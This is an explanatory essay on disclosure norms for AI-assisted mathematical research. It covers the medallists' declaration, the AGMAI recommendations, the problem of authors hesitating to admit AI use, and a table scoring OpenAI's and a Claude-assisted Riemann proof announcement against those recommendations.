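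The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Tao regretted that he and the other medallists hadn't consulted other mathematicians as widely as the Leiden group had, but they thought the matter too urgent to wait. Gowers, who belongs to AGMAI, didn't sign and published his reasons.

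Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao now calls it "that infamous advertisement" and thinks the situation has become much worse. The appearance ties him to OpenAI, whether or not the company paid him, but it didn't stop him from criticising the industry.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their idea of what understanding means. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks it may similarly take "a village of mathematicians" to understand a proof from an AI system.

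Nguyen's employer benefits if his view prevails, but readers can judge his argument without trusting him. The argument's weak point is that people wrote the classification, so somebody understood each part when it was published. With an AI proof, mathematicians have to start from nothing, and they may not particularly want to do the work. AGMAI recommends that companies pay for that work, which would partly address the problem.

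The Association for Human Mathematics rejects this way of publishing altogether. Mathematicians launched the association in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, though they had begun planning it earlier. After the October release, the association wrote that OpenAI had ignored the "central premise" of AGMAI's advice and shown "total disregard" for the norms of research. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

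AHM is right that OpenAI ignored AGMAI's first request, but "total disregard" is an overstatement. AGMAI wrote its other recommendations for companies that continue such testing, and OpenAI followed some of them. A boycott could also backfire on critics, because OpenAI might publish with even less outside scrutiny if mathematicians refused to work with it, although they could still check its papers independently.

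Other mathematicians welcomed the results. According to TechSpot, Alex Kontorovich wrote of the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". His praise doesn't contradict most of the criticism, since a result can be worth a Fields Medal even if the company that published it should have disclosed much more.

### The cost of admitting AI use

Individual mathematicians have their own reasons to keep quiet about using AI. *The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on the website of Washington University in St. Louis' mathematics department, describes colleagues who use AI every day but hesitate to mention it in a paper. Nobody rewards them for disclosing it, and a sceptical referee may mark them down. They fear that readers who learn AI helped will conclude that it had the ideas. They aren't worried that readers will think the proof is wrong, since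 anyone can check it.

The essay treats this as a coordination problem. If everyone disclosed their use of AI, doing so would be as unremarkable as citing a software package, but those who disclose first are at a disadvantage, so each author waits for the others. The essay proposes separating routine help, such as typesetting and literature searches, from help with the strategy of the proof. Authors could then disclose routine help without seeming to admit that AI had shaped the proof.

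The argument is plausible, but the essay has no figures on how often referees penalise such papers. John, Loewenstein and colleagues found that reviewers at a medical journal barely reacted to disclosures of financial conflicts. Reviewers may respond differently to disclosures of AI use, because these directly affect how much credit an author deserves.

Weaver and colleagues consider requiring a statement even from authors who haven't used AI in any substantive way, as many journals already do for conflicts of interest. At present, silence may mean that the authors didn't use AI, thought its help too minor to mention or decided to hide it. A required statement would force authors who want to hide their use of AI to lie explicitly, which many people are less willing to do than to say nothing.

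Vague disclosure requirements don't achieve much, however. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose their use of AI. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. The later proofs in one had no substance, but it got good scores from experts who had read only its polished opening pages. Authors who broke the disclosure rule were rarely punished, and few of those who disclosed their use gave enough detail to be useful.

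One group admitted in its reply to the referees that it hadn't read its own submission, which language models had written entirely. The group was testing whether such papers could get past human referees and planned to train its model on their feedback. Submissions were anonymous, so Kretschmer couldn't tell whether a company was behind any of them, though he suspects some were. If so, unpaid referees were providing the kind of expert criticism that companies buy from Mercor's contractors.

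AI companies face a similar coordination problem, but they have different facts to hide. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each disclosed how many problems they tried in at least one project. A competitor that reports only its successes can look better than either, even if its model is worse. A company therefore has little reason to publish its failures unless its rivals have to do the same. Academics who collaborate with a company can face both pressures, because they may get less credit for the proof if they mention the model, and readers may doubt what they say about the model if they mention a payment.

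### Three announcements compared

The table scores three announcements against AGMAI's recommendations. It also includes two rows on funding and staff ties, which AGMAI doesn't cover. "Unknown" means that public accounts don't give enough information to decide.

| Item | Unit distance proof, 20 May | OpenAI's 722 papers, 6 October | Riemann hypothesis proof, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Four months before the recommendations | One week after | Seven weeks after |
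| No testing on proprietary models | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Related work cited | Partly met: experts found uncredited sources | Partly met: OpenAI promises better citations in future | Unknown |
| Model named | Not met | Not met | Partly met: Claude, but not a public version |
| Prompts | Partly met: the prompt, but not the instruction that produced it | Partly met: for ten results | Unknown |
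| Summary of the reasoning | Met | Partly met: for ten results | Partly met: a few steps described in a letter |
| Time and cost | Not met | Partly met: an average | Partly met: 41 days, cost unknown |
| How the problems were chosen | Partly met: part of a test on Erdős problems | Not met | Met: Alpöge's letter gives a timeline |
| Failures on comparable problems | Not met | Partly met: about 4,000 tried, difficulty not stated | Unknown |
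| Independent repository | Unknown | Not met: OpenAI runs it | Not met: personal website |
| Formal proof | Unknown | Partly met: complete for 42% | Met |
| No use as marketing | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| *Added:* funding | Partly met: no statement on fees to outside experts | Partly met: no statement on fees to outside experts | Unknown: no statement found on who paid for computing |
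| *Added:* staff ties | Partly met: company named, staff not listed | Partly met: company named, staff not listed | Met: Alpöge's job is public |

Some of these marks are debatable, especially those for marketing. OpenAI quoted the outside experts' most flattering phrases in its May announcement. It was more restrained in its October post, but also said there that it was preparing to release the model. Anthropic issued no announcement on the day of the Riemann proof, although Alpöge's letter contained warm praise for its product.

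Neither AGMAI's recommendations nor the Leiden Declaration existed yet in May, so the low marks for that month don't show that OpenAI disregarded anyone's advice. OpenAI's staff had also verified and rewritten the proof, so even under the later recommendations the company could have argued that people understood the result and that the detailed list didn't apply.

The October release is a fairer test, since OpenAI says it consulted AGMAI and drew on its recommendations. Judged strictly, the release doesn't fully meet any item, mainly because AGMAI asks for details of every result. OpenAI had only a week to respond to the published recommendations, and preparing 372 sets of records takes time. It also acknowledged some of the shortcomings, saying that it was still looking for a repository that would meet AGMAI's guidelines and warning in its notes that results without formal proofs might contain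 errors, as reported by Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

OpenAI didn't name the model or say how it had chosen the problems. A lack of time doesn't explain this, because the company must have known both before the release and could have explained them in a paragraph.

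The recommendations fit the Riemann proof less well, because AGMAI addressed them to companies and Alpöge published the proof himself. If Amodei approved the announcement, as Alpöge had asked him to, it would be reasonable to hold Anthropic to the recommendations too. The proof also falls between AGMAI's two categories, because Alpöge guided the work and could explain its main ideas but admitted he hadn't yet mastered the surrounding mathematics.

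Alpöge's disclosures are strongest on what readers most need to know to allow for a conflict of interest. Readers know who employs him, and he describes his own part in the work. Publishing all 250,000 pages of his work with Claude might be impractical, but the exchanges around the √X suggestion would be a manageable start.
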